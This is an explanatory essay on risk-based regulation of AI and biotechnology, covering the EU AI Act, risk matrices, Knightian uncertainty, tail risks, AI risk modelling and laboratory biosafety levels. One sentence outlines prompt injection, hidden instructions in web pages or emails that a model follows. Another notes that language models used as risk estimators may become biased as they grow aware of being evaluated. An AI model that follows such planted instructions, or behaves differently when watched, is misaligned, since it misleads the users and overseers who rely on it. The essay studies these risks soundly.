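# Risk-based regulation of AI and biotechnology, and its limits under uncertainty

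## What risk-based regulation is and what it needs to know

Risk-based regulation means making and enforcing rules so that the heaviest duties, or the authorities' closest attention, fall on whatever is most likely to do serious harm, while the rest is left largely alone. Biologists have worked under a version of it since the 1970s, when they began to sort experiments into levels of laboratory containment. The European Union built its AI Act, the 2024 law on artificial intelligence, on the same idea, and food inspectors, bank supervisors and environmental agencies in many countries use it too. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, compared European meat inspection with Australian financial supervision and found that the term does not refer to an agreed set of practices. In both systems, though, someone assesses risks, sorts firms or products by the result,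 and treats the groups differently.

Risk-based regulation depends on someone being able to assess the risk. Regulators can do this for an old technology with a long accident record mostly by counting past accidents. A new technology may have no accidents to count yet, but regulators still have to assign it to a risk category.

### Hazard, exposure and risk

A hazard is something that can cause harm, however unlikely that harm is. Exposure is contact between the hazard and people, animals or the environment. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A flask of a deadly virus is the same hazard in a locked freezer as on an open bench, but people are more likely to be exposed to it on the bench, so the risk is higher. A government responds to the hazard if it bans the virus outright, and to the risk if it allows work on the virus only inside a sealed cabinet.

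*Article 3* of the EU AI Act has a legal version of the last definition, in which risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. EU lawmakers left it unchanged when they amended the Act in 2026. The definition does not specify how to combine probability and severity. The textbook method is to multiply them, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of a €1 million loss counts as €1,000. *Really responsive risk-based regulation* (Black and Baldwin, 2010), a study of how agencies in several countries use risk scores, reports that regulators' scoring formulas follow this method only loosely.

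### From a harm to a set of duties

Suppose a legislature wants to regulate software that ranks job applicants. Its officials first identify the harms the software might cause, such as unfairly rejecting women or older people, or leaking what applicants wrote about their health. They then estimate how likely each harm is and how severe it would be. They use those estimates to place the software in a tier, a legal category with a fixed set of duties, ranging from none to prohibition. The AI Act puts such software in its "high-risk" tier, the strictest one that still permits a product. Developers whose products are in the same tier face the same testing and paperwork, regardless of how careful they are.

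Developers and authorities are then supposed to monitor what happens once people use the product, and lawmakers are supposed to revise the tiers or the duties if the first estimate proves wrong. The AI Act's definitions provide for this with a system for collecting experience after sale and a category of "serious incident" that includes deaths and lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, has already revised the rules once. It postponed the duties for high-risk systems and banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who have not consented. But lawmakers can revise rules for reasons that have little to do with risk, and postponing a duty does not mean they found the risk smaller than expected.

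A regulator must also decide, before estimating any risk, how much harm to accept. Black and Baldwin call this the regulator's risk appetite and observe that politics usually determines it. An agency has to guess how much failure ministers, newspapers and the public will forgive.

### Two practices that share the name

Much of the good reputation of risk-based regulation comes from inspection, which is a different business from writing laws.

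In 2004 the British Chancellor asked Philip Hampton to find ways of reducing the burden of inspections and forms without weakening protection. In *Reducing administrative burdens*, Hampton (2005) counted 63 national regulators and 468 local authorities making more than three million inspections a year, and found that many were poorly targeted. Local trading standards officers had visited only 60 per cent of high-risk premises in 2002–03, while making more than 70,000 inspections of low-risk ones. They had checked 22 per cent of alcohol measures in pubs and shops and found 2 per cent of those inaccurate, but had checked only 10 per cent of traders' weights, where they found 6 per cent inaccurate. Hampton recommended that every regulator use a comprehensive risk assessment to direct its inspections. British regulators soon had a statutory duty to do so, and Baldwin and Black (2016) describe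 the approach as a key element of reform programmes across much of the OECD.

The Hampton review was meant to change only how often businesses were inspected. It expressly left the standards alone, and did not consider which areas the state should regulate or how strictly. A shop with crooked scales might be inspected more often than a shop with accurate ones, but the same law applied to both. Under the AI Act, the legal duties themselves increase with the risk tier.

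This difference greatly affects what each needs to know. An inspectorate inspects thousands of similar premises and learns an error rate from every round of visits. Hampton also insisted that it choose a small share of inspections at random, partly to test the risk scores. If a score is wrong, the agency can correct it the next year. A legislature that sets tiers for a new technology classifies whole groups of products at once, including some that nobody has built, and may wait years for the first evidence on whether it chose well.

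Even inspectorates struggle when the harm is rare. Black and Baldwin wrote just after the banking crisis of 2007–09, when many people thought Britain's risk-based financial supervision had failed. Supervisors had scored firms one at a time, and one lesson Black and Baldwin draw is that supervisors also needed to assess risks arising across the whole financial system.

### What the numbers cannot settle

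The case for sorting by risk is still strong. No regulator has the staff to enforce every rule everywhere, so every regulator has to choose what to enforce. Black and Baldwin argue that a risk framework brings those choices into the open, where people can challenge them. It can also save a lot of unnecessary work. Auditors found in 2002 that England's Environment Agency was inspecting a pet cemetery eight times a year. After the agency began scoring waste sites by risk, its annual inspections of those sites fell from 125,000 to 84,000. When duties scale with risk, makers of harmless products also avoid costs that only a dangerous product could justify.

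What the model does not supply is a goal. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, distinguishes four that a regulator might have:

- zero risk: eliminate the risk entirely;
- acceptable risk: bring it down to a level that the regulator has decided to tolerate;
- feasibility: reduce it until the cost becomes unbearable;
- proportionality: balance the reduction in risk against what it costs.

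The AI Act is based on proportionality. Waisman, who compares the two approaches, notes that parts of the US Clean Air Act and Clean Water Act use a feasibility standard instead. Even so, cost-benefit analysis has dominated American regulatory policy since the Reagan administration.

The choice changes the answer even when the science is perfect. In *What Does Risk-Based Regulation Mean?* (The Regulatory Review, 2019), Coglianese imagines a regulator who knows every figure with near certainty but can act on only one of four problems. In his example, the benefit of acting on a problem equals its risk.

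| Option | Probability | Harm | Risk | Cost of acting | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | $100 | $10 | $55 | −$45 |
| B | 0.3 | $80 | $24 | $40 | −$16 |
| C | 0.5 | $60 | $30 | $25 | $5 |
| D | 0.7 | $40 | $28 | $10 | $18 |

A regulator who targets the biggest hazard picks A, while one who targets the biggest risk picks C. If any risk above $20 is unacceptable, B, C and D qualify. If any cost above $35 is too high, only C and D qualify. A regulator who applies proportionality picks D. Coglianese concludes that "risk-informed" would be a more accurate name than "risk-based".

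Black and Baldwin give a similar example with two invented companies. Scatterco presents 90 units of risk and Millco 80, so a regulator who ranks by risk starts with Scatterco. But because Scatterco is disorganised and spread over many sites, £5,000 of enforcement would lower its risk by only 20 units, while the same money spent on Millco would lower its risk by 60. A regulator also cannot ignore the bottom of the ranking, because low-risk firms and activities tend to make up most of what it oversees, as Black and Baldwin (2012) point out in *When risk-based regulation aims low*.

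### When nobody knows the probability

Coglianese's regulator had a probability for every option. In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the economist Frank Knight used "risk" only for cases like this, where someone can measure the probability. He used "uncertainty" for cases where no one can, and thought the two were so different that a measurable uncertainty was hardly an uncertainty at all.

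Andy Stirling, who studies scientific advice to governments, extended the distinction in *Keep it complex* (2010) and related work. Stirling's scheme has two axes, which *The policy landscape and challenges of disaster risk financing* describes as knowledge of possible outcomes and knowledge of their likelihood. Each kind of knowledge can be reliable or unreliable, which gives four states.

*Risk* is the state in which both the possible harms and their likelihood are well known. Meat inspectors know what *Salmonella* does to people and can count how many carcasses carry it. A bank that runs an AI fraud filter over millions of card payments can count how many honest customers the filter blocks.

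*Uncertainty* means that people can describe a harm but have no well-founded probability for it. For example, a virus that researchers have made more transmissible might escape from a laboratory and start an epidemic, or criminals might use a general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, to shut down a power grid. There are too few past cases of either to estimate how often it would happen.

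*Ambiguity* arises when experts disagree about which outcomes matter or what question to ask, even if the likelihoods are clear. One adviser on genetically modified crops asks whether they are safe, while another asks whether they are worse than the crops farmers grow now. An employer may know exactly how often its hiring software rejects older applicants and still face a dispute over whether that rate is unfair.

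*Ignorance* means that some of the possible harms are unknown, so examples can be identified only in hindsight. Stirling cites the spongiform encephalopathies, the group of brain diseases that includes "mad cow" disease. Authorities were slow to take their unfamiliar routes of transmission seriously. In AI, companies had been building products on language models for about two years before security researchers publicly described prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email and the model follows them. Nobody could have estimated the probability of such an attack in 2020, because nobody had identified it as a possible harm.

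The *Introduction to the Special Issue on Climate Ethics* summarises the philosopher Dominic Roser's argument that the distinction between risk and uncertainty is irrelevant in practice. He holds that people can almost always form some subjective probability, and should use even a poor one if it is the best available. This seems right, or at least hard to refute, as advice to a single decision-maker, but it helps a regulator less. Assigning a tier is a public decision that binds people who disagree with it. If one competent expert puts the chance of a disaster at one in a hundred and another at one in a million, their estimates may well lead to different tiers, with no evidence to choose between them.

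The problem also arises with familiar technologies. Stirling compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of different energy sources, one of the most mature fields of quantitative risk assessment. Many gave tiny margins of error or none, yet results across the studies differed by many orders of magnitude and could support almost any ranking of the technologies. A policymaker who read only one study would not have seen this disagreement. Black and Baldwin also complain that regulators often work under uncertainty while the language of risk hides this, and Fry makes the same criticism of AI law.

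### Proxies, and two ways to be wrong

Legislators cannot observe risk directly, so they assign tiers by a proxy, an observable feature that they hope correlates with risk. The regimes for biology and AI rely on six kinds of proxy.

| Proxy | What decides the tier | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use | What the product is for | AI software that ranks job applicants |
| Technique | How somebody made it | A plant with an edited genome |
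| List | Whether its name is on an official list | A particular virus or toxin |
| Quantity | How much there is of something measurable | The number of arithmetic operations spent on training an AI model |
| Capability | What it can do in tests | An AI model that can give expert help with a weapon |
| Outcome | What an activity produces, or what experts expect it to produce | An experiment likely to make a virus spread more easily |

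The proxies that are easiest to check tend to be furthest from the harm. Anyone can check whether an organism is on a list, but a list cannot include an organism that nobody has described. Regulators can count the operations used to train a model, but two models with the same count can differ in what they can do. Use is closer to the harm, but the AI Act defines a system's intended purpose by what its provider writes in the instructions, advertising and technical documents, so the company supplies the information that determines its system's risk tier. Capability and outcome are closer still, but they require somebody to design a good test or predict the result of an experiment, which brings back much of the difficulty that the proxy was meant to avoid.

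Any proxy will misclassify some things. Over-classification puts something in a stricter tier than its true risk warrants, and under-classification puts it in a laxer one. Stirling cites halogenated hydrocarbons as an example of a substance that seemed inert and benign. They turned out to damage the ozone layer, so their early treatment was under-classification with global effects. Over-classification burdens companies, which notice the needless duties and complain, while under-classification injures people who do not yet know they will be harmed.

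Where the proxy is a matter of degree, the regulator must also pick a threshold, the value at which a stricter tier begins. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If 50 of 1,000 products are truly dangerous, a given threshold might put 40 of them in the strict tier along with 150 harmless products, leaving 10 products under-classified and 150 over-classified. A lower threshold might catch 48 of the dangerous products but also put 400 harmless ones in the strict tier. Only a better proxy can reduce both errors together, and to tell whether a proxy is better, the regulator needs to know which 50 products were dangerous. Hampton's inspectors could find out by visiting a random sample of shops, but no regulator can draw a random sample of pandemics.

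## How risk ratings fail when probabilities are unknown

Officials without such a sample often turn to a risk matrix, a table with categories of probability along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a rating, usually shown by colour, with green for low risk, yellow for medium and red for high. Someone who cannot tell whether an accident has a 2 per cent or a 6 per cent chance can usually still call it "unlikely" and look up the rating. The World Health Organization uses matrices to assess outbreaks, and Britain's National Health Service has its own version for hospitals. The tiers of a risk-based law also reduce probability and severity to one of a few labels.

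### Ratings in the wrong order

Cox (2008) showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a risk matrix can give a wrong answer even when its user knows the exact probability and severity of every risk. In the smallest possible matrix, probability and severity each run from 0 to 1, with one cut-off at 0.5. A risk above the cut-off on both scales rates high, a risk above it on only one rates medium, and the rest rate low.

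| Risk | Probability | Severity | Product | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.30 | High |
| B | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.43 | Medium |

An agency that works down from the top will deal with A first, although B is about 40 per cent larger.

The problem is that a risk matrix has rectangular cells, while risks of equal size lie on a curve. On a graph of probability against severity, this curve slopes downward, because a higher severity needs a lower probability to give the same product. The curve therefore crosses several cells, wherever the cut-offs are.

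Cox then set three conditions for a sensible matrix, which Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains step by step. Every red risk must be larger than every green one. A small rise in probability and severity must not take a risk from green to red without passing through yellow. Risks of equal size must get the same colour, at least for red and green. Only one three-colour 3×3 matrix meets these conditions. Its left column and bottom row are green, its top right cell is red, and the other three cells are yellow.

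The bottom row, which holds the least probable harms, is green however severe the harm, and this should worry anyone who regulates catastrophes. Coloring its right-hand cell red would break the first condition, because that cell also contains harms with a probability close to zero. The permitted matrix also misranks some risks. If the cells are equal in size, a harm with probability 0.33 and severity 1 is green, while one with probability 0.34 and severity 0.34 is yellow, although the green risk is nearly three times as large.

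The ratings get worse when severe harms are rarer than mild ones. Suppose that, in the matrix with one cut-off, probability always equals 0.75 minus severity. A harm with severity 0.7 then has a probability of 0.05, so its risk is 0.035, and it rates medium. A harm with severity 0.4 has a probability of 0.35, so its risk is 0.14, and it rates low. Every medium risk is smaller than every low one, so an agency would do better to choose between them by tossing a coin. Cox calls such ratings "worse than useless". Severe harms are commonly rarer than mild ones. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, point out that risk management itself produces this pattern, because people work hardest to make the worst accidents rare.

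Cox also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10 per cent of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Most of the other pairs share a rating or have ratings that could be in either order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists 24 such problems and recommends replacing matrices with full probability distributions.

### The same evidence in two tiers

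Suppose an agency following that advice has to classify a new kind of experiment that would kill 10 million people if it went wrong. Its experts agree only that the annual probability of this is between one in a million and one in a thousand. Published estimates of the chance that laboratory work will start a pandemic span an even wider range. The experts have no reason to favour any part of their range, so the agency treats each factor of ten as equally likely, which statisticians call a log-uniform distribution.

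The expected loss is then somewhere between 10 and 10,000 deaths a year. The median probability is about one in 32,000, which gives 316 deaths. The mean probability is the width of the range divided by the natural logarithm of the ratio between its ends:

(0.001 − 0.000001) / ln(1,000) ≈ 0.000145

This gives a mean of about 1,446 deaths. If the strict tier begins at 1,000 expected deaths a year, the experiment falls in the strict tier when rated by the mean but in a laxer tier when rated by the median. An official following the maximin rule, which considers only the worst case, would use 10,000.

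An agency that wants to minimise deaths on average should use the mean, which is the expected loss. But 90 per cent of the mean comes from the top third of the distribution, the probabilities above one in 10,000, so the answer depends heavily on why the experts stopped at one in a thousand. It also depends on the bottom of the range. If an optimist persuades the others to extend the range down to one in a billion, the mean falls to about 724 deaths and the experiment drops out of the strict tier, even though the experts have only become less sure and have learned nothing that makes the worst case less plausible.

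### The chance that the argument is wrong

Sometimes an agency does get a single, reassuringly small number, usually from a technical report. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that it should not use the number as it stands. A report that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion gives the probability on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability that matters is

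P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the argument has only a one in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw, and that the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also one in 1,000. The first term is then almost exactly one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

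One in 1,000 is, if anything, a low estimate of the chance that the report's argument is flawed. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They divide the possible mistakes in an argument into errors of theory, model and calculation. To predict whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, for instance, astronomers need an adequate theory of gravity, a model that includes the right planets, and correct arithmetic. The chance that the whole argument holds is the product of the chances that each of the three does. Even the arithmetic is less reliable than it seems. Hospital staff have good reason to be careful, yet they get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, and NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999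 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

If a report gives a middling estimate of a risk, a flaw in the report could just as well mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. Allowing for the flaw also hardly changes the estimate, and might turn 10 per cent into 10.001 per cent. But if the estimate is one in a billion, the true risk can be only slightly lower, while it could be much higher.

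With the figures above, no single argument can bring the estimated probability below about one in a million, so no applicant relying on one argument could qualify for a laxer regulatory tier that required one in ten million, however good its analysis. A second argument helps only if it is independent of the first. Two independent arguments, each with a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, would both be flawed in only one in a million cases, and the estimate would fall to about two in a billion. Independent arguments are hard to find when specialists in a field share the same training and models.

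*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the argument to courts hearing lawsuits over risky experiments. It notes that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference on global catastrophes. A judge who took such a figure at face value would have to believe that physicists make a relevant mistake less than once in 10⁴⁰ arguments.

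### Losses with no known ceiling

The earlier example assumed that the experiment would kill exactly 10 million people, but in practice nobody knows how severe a catastrophe would be either. Suppose an event that kills 1,000 people has a one in 100 chance of happening each year, and each tenfold increase in deaths makes it five times rarer. The 1,000-death event adds 10 expected deaths a year, the 10,000-death event adds 20, the next adds 40, and so on. An analyst who stops at a million deaths gets a total of 150, while one who continues to a billion gets 1,270. The largest and rarest events contribute the most to the total, and they are also the least understood.

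A distribution has "fat tails" if the probability of an outcome falls only slowly as outcomes become more extreme. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) argues that ignorance itself produces fat tails. He starts with the usual assumption that future economic growth follows a bell curve, which has thin tails. However, economists do not know how wide the curve is and have to estimate its width from a limited number of observations. Averaging over all the widths that fit the data gives a Student's t-distribution, which looks much the same in the middle but has fatter tails. On a bell curve of known width, an outcome at least five standard deviations below the average has a probability of about one in 3.5 million. If the width is estimated from roughly ten observations, the corresponding probability is about one in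 3,700.

Weitzman combined this with the ordinary idea that an extra euro is worth more to the poor than to the rich. In the standard formula, as consumption approaches zero, the value of one more unit rises without limit, and faster than the probability in the fat tail falls. The sum of value times probability over all outcomes is therefore infinite. Society should then be willing to give up almost anything today for one guaranteed unit of consumption in the future. No finite amount of data removes the problem.

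To get a usable answer, Weitzman set a minimum level of consumption and tied it to the value that people place on the survival of civilisation. The minimum is about 1 per cent of today's consumption if that value is 100 times a person's annual consumption, and about 0.1 per cent if it is 1,000 times. His "dismal theorem" is that the expected value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption grows without limit as the value placed on survival grows. A cost-benefit analysis of a possible catastrophe can therefore depend on a number that nobody knows how to estimate. For climate change, Weitzman guessed at a 5 per cent chance of more than 10 °C of eventual warming and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20 °C, figures he called "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

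Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem depends on very strong assumptions, including that zero consumption is infinitely bad. If a $10 trillion programme could deflect an asteroid, then under Weitzman's formula, humanity should pay for it however small the chance of an impact, even one in 10 to the power of a million. In practice, societies accept tiny risks of ruin when preventing them is extremely expensive.

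The theorem also holds only if the tail is fat enough. In a simplified version, Nordhaus showed that the infinite result appears only if α, which measures people's aversion to risk, is at least k + 1, where k measures how quickly deep losses become rare. He estimated k at about 4 for all disasters and about 2.4 for the very worst, using falls in national output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. With k at 3, α would have to be at least 4, whereas Weitzman used 2. Nordhaus added that ice-core records seem to rule out warming of more than about 12 °C from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and a quantity with an upper limit cannot have an infinite tail.

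Nordhaus seems to be right about the infinity. The evidence from economic history is less convincing, since the worst recession since 1950 may be a poor guide to the worst that a changed climate could do. But even a finite loss can cause trouble for a regulator. Nordhaus distinguishes "strong tail dominance", where the best policy keeps changing as more extreme events are considered, from "weak tail dominance", where the best policy eventually settles but the tail still has a large effect on it. A planner deciding how far to build from an earthquake fault might start with the worst quake in 100 years, then check the worst in 1,000 and 10,000. If the safe distance grows from 100 metres to 200 and then levels off at 220, the tail is weakly dominant, but a planner who stopped at the 100-year quake would still have built much too close to the fault. Nordhaus accepts that tails can matter in this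 weaker way, and names asteroids, financial meltdowns and "robotic enslavement" as other candidates for severe tail events.

### Putting numbers on AI risk

People still have to make decisions when probabilities are unknown. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) gives the example of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which NASA launched in 1986 despite warnings from the engineer Roger Boisjoly and several colleagues. Their warnings were based on professional judgement, without large statistical trials to support them, but NASA still had to launch or wait. The paper argues that when doing nothing also has consequences, there is no alternative to using rough, contested probabilities from experts.

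AI researchers have been trying to make such probabilities less rough. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) draw on a workshop with 22 experts to compare two main methods. The first, which Malcolm Murray and colleagues proposed in 2025, starts with a scenario, such as criminals using an AI model to break into company networks. Analysts use historical data to estimate how often criminals would try this without AI, how likely they would be to complete each step, and how much damage they would do. They then ask experts how much a given score on an AI hacking test should change each estimate, and run thousands of simulations to get a range for the annual damage. Steve Barrett and colleagues applied the method to several types of cyberattack and found that AI increased the risk across them, in some cases by making attackers more capable and in others by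 letting them attack more often or letting less skilled people join in.

The second method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables joined by arrows, with a table of probabilities showing how each variable depends on those that point to it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes it for cyber risk. Suppose, in an invented example with two variables, that there is a 30 per cent chance that a new AI model can write fraudulent emails as well as an expert. If it can, a campaign of such emails has a 20 per cent chance of getting criminals into a given company's computer systems. If it cannot, the chance is 5 per cent. The overall chance is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 9.5 per cent. If testers then find that the model does write at expert level, the chance rises to 20 per cent. The calculation also works backwards. If investigators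 learn that a campaign using the model has succeeded, the probability that it writes at expert level rises from 30 to 63 per cent.

A Bayesian network lets a regulator adjust a risk estimate gradually as the evidence changes, whereas AI companies' capability thresholds mostly work as yes-or-no cut-offs. But somebody has to supply the network's probabilities, and a yes-or-no variable that depends on ten other yes-or-no variables needs 1,024 of them. A standard network also cannot represent feedback, such as defenders improving their filters after each attack.

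Both methods need someone to have thought of the danger first. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) addresses the harder case of ignorance, where nobody has. It proposes that one team write detailed stories of catastrophes that have never happened, and that a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate their probabilities and losses, repeatedly. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In one official exercise, they had to estimate their losses from a car bomb that spreads 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, with the wind from the south-west. Carpenter and colleagues use a mathematical model to show that repeated rounds of storytelling and underwriting give better estimates than past events alone, under what they consider reasonable assumptions about the costs of the process. They do not claim that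 it can eliminate unimagined harms.

Risk modellers acknowledge that most current models treat the steps of an attack as independent, although an AI system that is good at one step is probably good at the others. If an attack has three steps, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance of completing all three is one in 1,000 if the steps are independent, and one in ten if success at the first guarantees success at the rest. Modelling the connections is laborious because the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 with five parameters to 45 with ten.

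There is also no obvious way to check the results. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but the AI catastrophes being modeled have not happened, and the models are meant to help prevent them. Specialists who understand both AI and a field such as biological weapons are scarce, so some researchers use language models in place of experts to estimate the danger of AI. Workshop participants found the idea promising enough to study, but the authors warn that such estimates may become biased as the systems grow more capable and more aware of being evaluated.

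The most awkward problem for regulators is that analysts can model only a few of the ways an AI system might cause harm, so their estimate of the total risk tends to be a lower bound. That is good enough for comparing two safety measures. But to place a system in a laxer tier, a regulator needs some assurance that the risk is below that tier's upper limit, which a lower bound cannot provide.

### The case for crude tiers

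With data this poor, extra detail can make a model worse. Many participants in the AI workshop doubted that complex models were worthwhile, since each added parameter is another guess, and the workshop paper suggests that simpler models may give more stable results. That is also the best argument for crude tiers. A short list of categories with written criteria may at least help an official who knows little to treat similar cases alike. The consultant Julian Talbot (2018) defends risk matrices on much the same grounds, and thinks the discussion they provoke is sometimes more useful than the rating.

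Vatanpour and her co-authors tested a matrix on real figures for 12 infections that Canadian patients could catch from donated blood. The severe infections were much rarer than the mild ones, which is the pattern Cox warned about. Even so, no infection rated low had a higher calculated risk than one rated medium. Epstein–Barr virus, rated medium, had a calculated risk of 90, while every infection rated low had a risk of 3 or less. They could produce the error Cox described only by adding invented data points. The test was fairly lenient, because they used their own severity scores both to fill in the matrix and to calculate the "true" risks. The low category also contained risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. They concluded that a matrix should only inform decisions.

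Whether crude tiers lead to better decisions than unaided judgement is less clear than their defenders suggest. Cox noted in 2008 that little research had rigorously tested whether matrices improve decisions, and the international standard on risk assessment warns that different people using the same matrix tend to reach quite different ratings. The blood example suggests that tiers can work when the differences between risks are large compared with the errors in estimating them. A common cold is clearly less dangerous than Ebola, even without precise probabilities. For the experiment with a thousandfold range, however, any boundary between 10 and 10,000 expected deaths would fall within the experts' uncertainty. Wolters Kluwer, a company that sells risk-management software, advises its customers to spend less time on whether a probability scores 3 or 4, and more on working out how an accident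 could happen and whether the barriers against it are reliable.

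## Laboratory biosafety levels since 1975

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to join DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, to DNA from a bacterium. One of his students wanted to know whether the combination would multiply inside *Escherichia coli*, a species that lives in the human gut. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how the microbiologist Robert Pollack heard of the plan and telephoned to object. Nobody knew whether such a bacterium could give a laboratory worker cancer. In 1974 a US National Academy of Sciences committee chaired by Berg asked scientists to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms), although these experiments were not known to have harmed anyone.

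### Grading by conjecture

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to resume recombinant DNA experiments. Afterwards, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) admitted in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* to "ignorance of the probability that the anticipated dangers will manifest themselves", which is uncertainty in Knight's sense.

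Scientists at the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA were uncertain about the risks of their experiments, but they graded them as minimal, low, moderate or high risk and matched each grade to a set of laboratory precautions. They called the grades interim and expected to move experiments up or down later. They thought a few experiments, such as copying genes for toxins or DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, were too dangerous for any existing laboratory.

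The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, turned this into detailed guidelines in June 1976. Singer (1977) explains in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* that because the hazards were conjectural, NIH set containment high at first and would lower it only on substantial evidence.

There were two kinds of containment, physical and biological. Physical containment had four levels. P1 required ordinary good practice with microbes. P2 and P3 added safeguards such as safety cabinets and rooms with lower air pressure than the rest of the building, and P4 required an isolated facility of the kind built for the deadliest germs. Biological containment meant working with organisms that could not live outside the laboratory. Most researchers used K-12, a strain of *E. coli* that had lived in laboratories since the 1920s. Ordinary K-12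 counted as EK1 when used with suitable vectors, the small DNA molecules or viruses that carry foreign genes into it. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the combination of strain and vector so that the foreign DNA had no more than a one in 100 million chance of surviving outside the laboratory. EK3 required tests in animals or people to confirm this.

In a "shotgun" experiment, researchers cut up all of an organism's DNA and insert the unsorted pieces into bacteria. The containment required for these experiments depended mainly on which organism the DNA came from.

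| Source of the DNA | Containment in 1976 |
|---|---|
| Primates | P4 with EK2, or P3 with EK3 |
| Other mammals and birds | P3 with EK2 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 with EK2 |
| Plants | P2 with EK1 |
| Harmless bacteria that naturally swap genes with *E. coli* | P1 with EK1 |

The containment rules used kinship to humans as a rough proxy for risk. Primate tissue seemed the most likely to contain a virus that could infect people, or genes that would cause harm in a human body. Embryonic tissue seemed less likely to carry viruses, so its DNA often qualified for a lower level. A researcher who purified a harmless fragment to 99 per cent could lower either physical or biological containment by one step. In January 1977 no EK3 system existed, so shotgun experiments with adult primate DNA had to be done in one of the few P4 laboratories.

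The ordering is sensible, but none of its rows was based on measurement. In *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*, Donald Fredrickson, who became NIH's director in 1975, describes the agency's advisory committee as "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure".

### How an experiment gets its level today

The four physical containment levels became today's biosafety levels, which apply to work with natural germs as well as engineered ones. The AI company Anthropic later modelled its AI Safety Levels on them.

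| Level | Typical organism | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Harmless strains such as K-12 | Clean benches, handwashing, no eating |
| BSL-2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted access, safety cabinets for work that makes airborne droplets |
| BSL-3 | Tuberculosis bacteria | Inward airflow, all open handling inside cabinets |
| BSL-4 | Ebola virus | Isolated laboratory, sealed cabinets or air-supplied suits, filtered exhaust |

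The four risk groups, which people often confuse with biosafety levels, classify organisms by how ill they make people, how they spread, and whether a vaccine or treatment exists. In the vocabulary of risk regulation, they grade the hazard, while biosafety levels apply to the laboratory and limit exposure to that hazard.

NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), which contains a draft of a new biosafety policy, sets out how to choose a biosafety level (BSL) based on an organism's risk group. The researcher starts with the risk group of the parent organism, then considers whether any genetic change makes it more or less dangerous, and then looks at the planned work, since spraying a virus into the air exposes people more than keeping it in a closed tube. A local biosafety committee makes its own assessment and may require a higher level. The same Risk Group 3 organism can therefore be assigned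 to BSL-2, BSL-3 or above. A separate policy covers research that makes pathogens more dangerous.

The draft uses simple proxies for judgements that are too contentious to leave open. Influenza viruses carry their genes in eight segments, and researchers can mix segments from different strains. The draft assigns such a hybrid to the level of whichever virus supplied most of the segments, so a virus with five segments from a Risk Group 3 strain goes to BSL-3. The count is a poor guide to what each segment does, and NIH evidently does not rely on it in every case, since a single gene from the 1918 pandemic virus is enough to require BSL-3 with extra precautions.

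When there is no basis for estimating a risk, the draft relies on cautious defaults. An organism missing from the risk-group lists does not automatically count as harmless. Researchers who combine genes from many sources must begin by assuming that every sequence works as it did in its original host. If a new organism has no recommended biosafety level, including one designed with the help of AI, researchers must wait for NIH to set the level before they begin work. These rules do not make the risk easier to estimate.

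### Why NIH relaxed the rules

Fredrickson thought the 1976 Guidelines clearly needed revision within six months. The molecular biologists who wrote them had included too few infection experts, who knew how hard it would be to turn E. coli K-12 into an epidemic germ. Part of the uncertainty at Asilomar came from having too few of these experts at the meeting.

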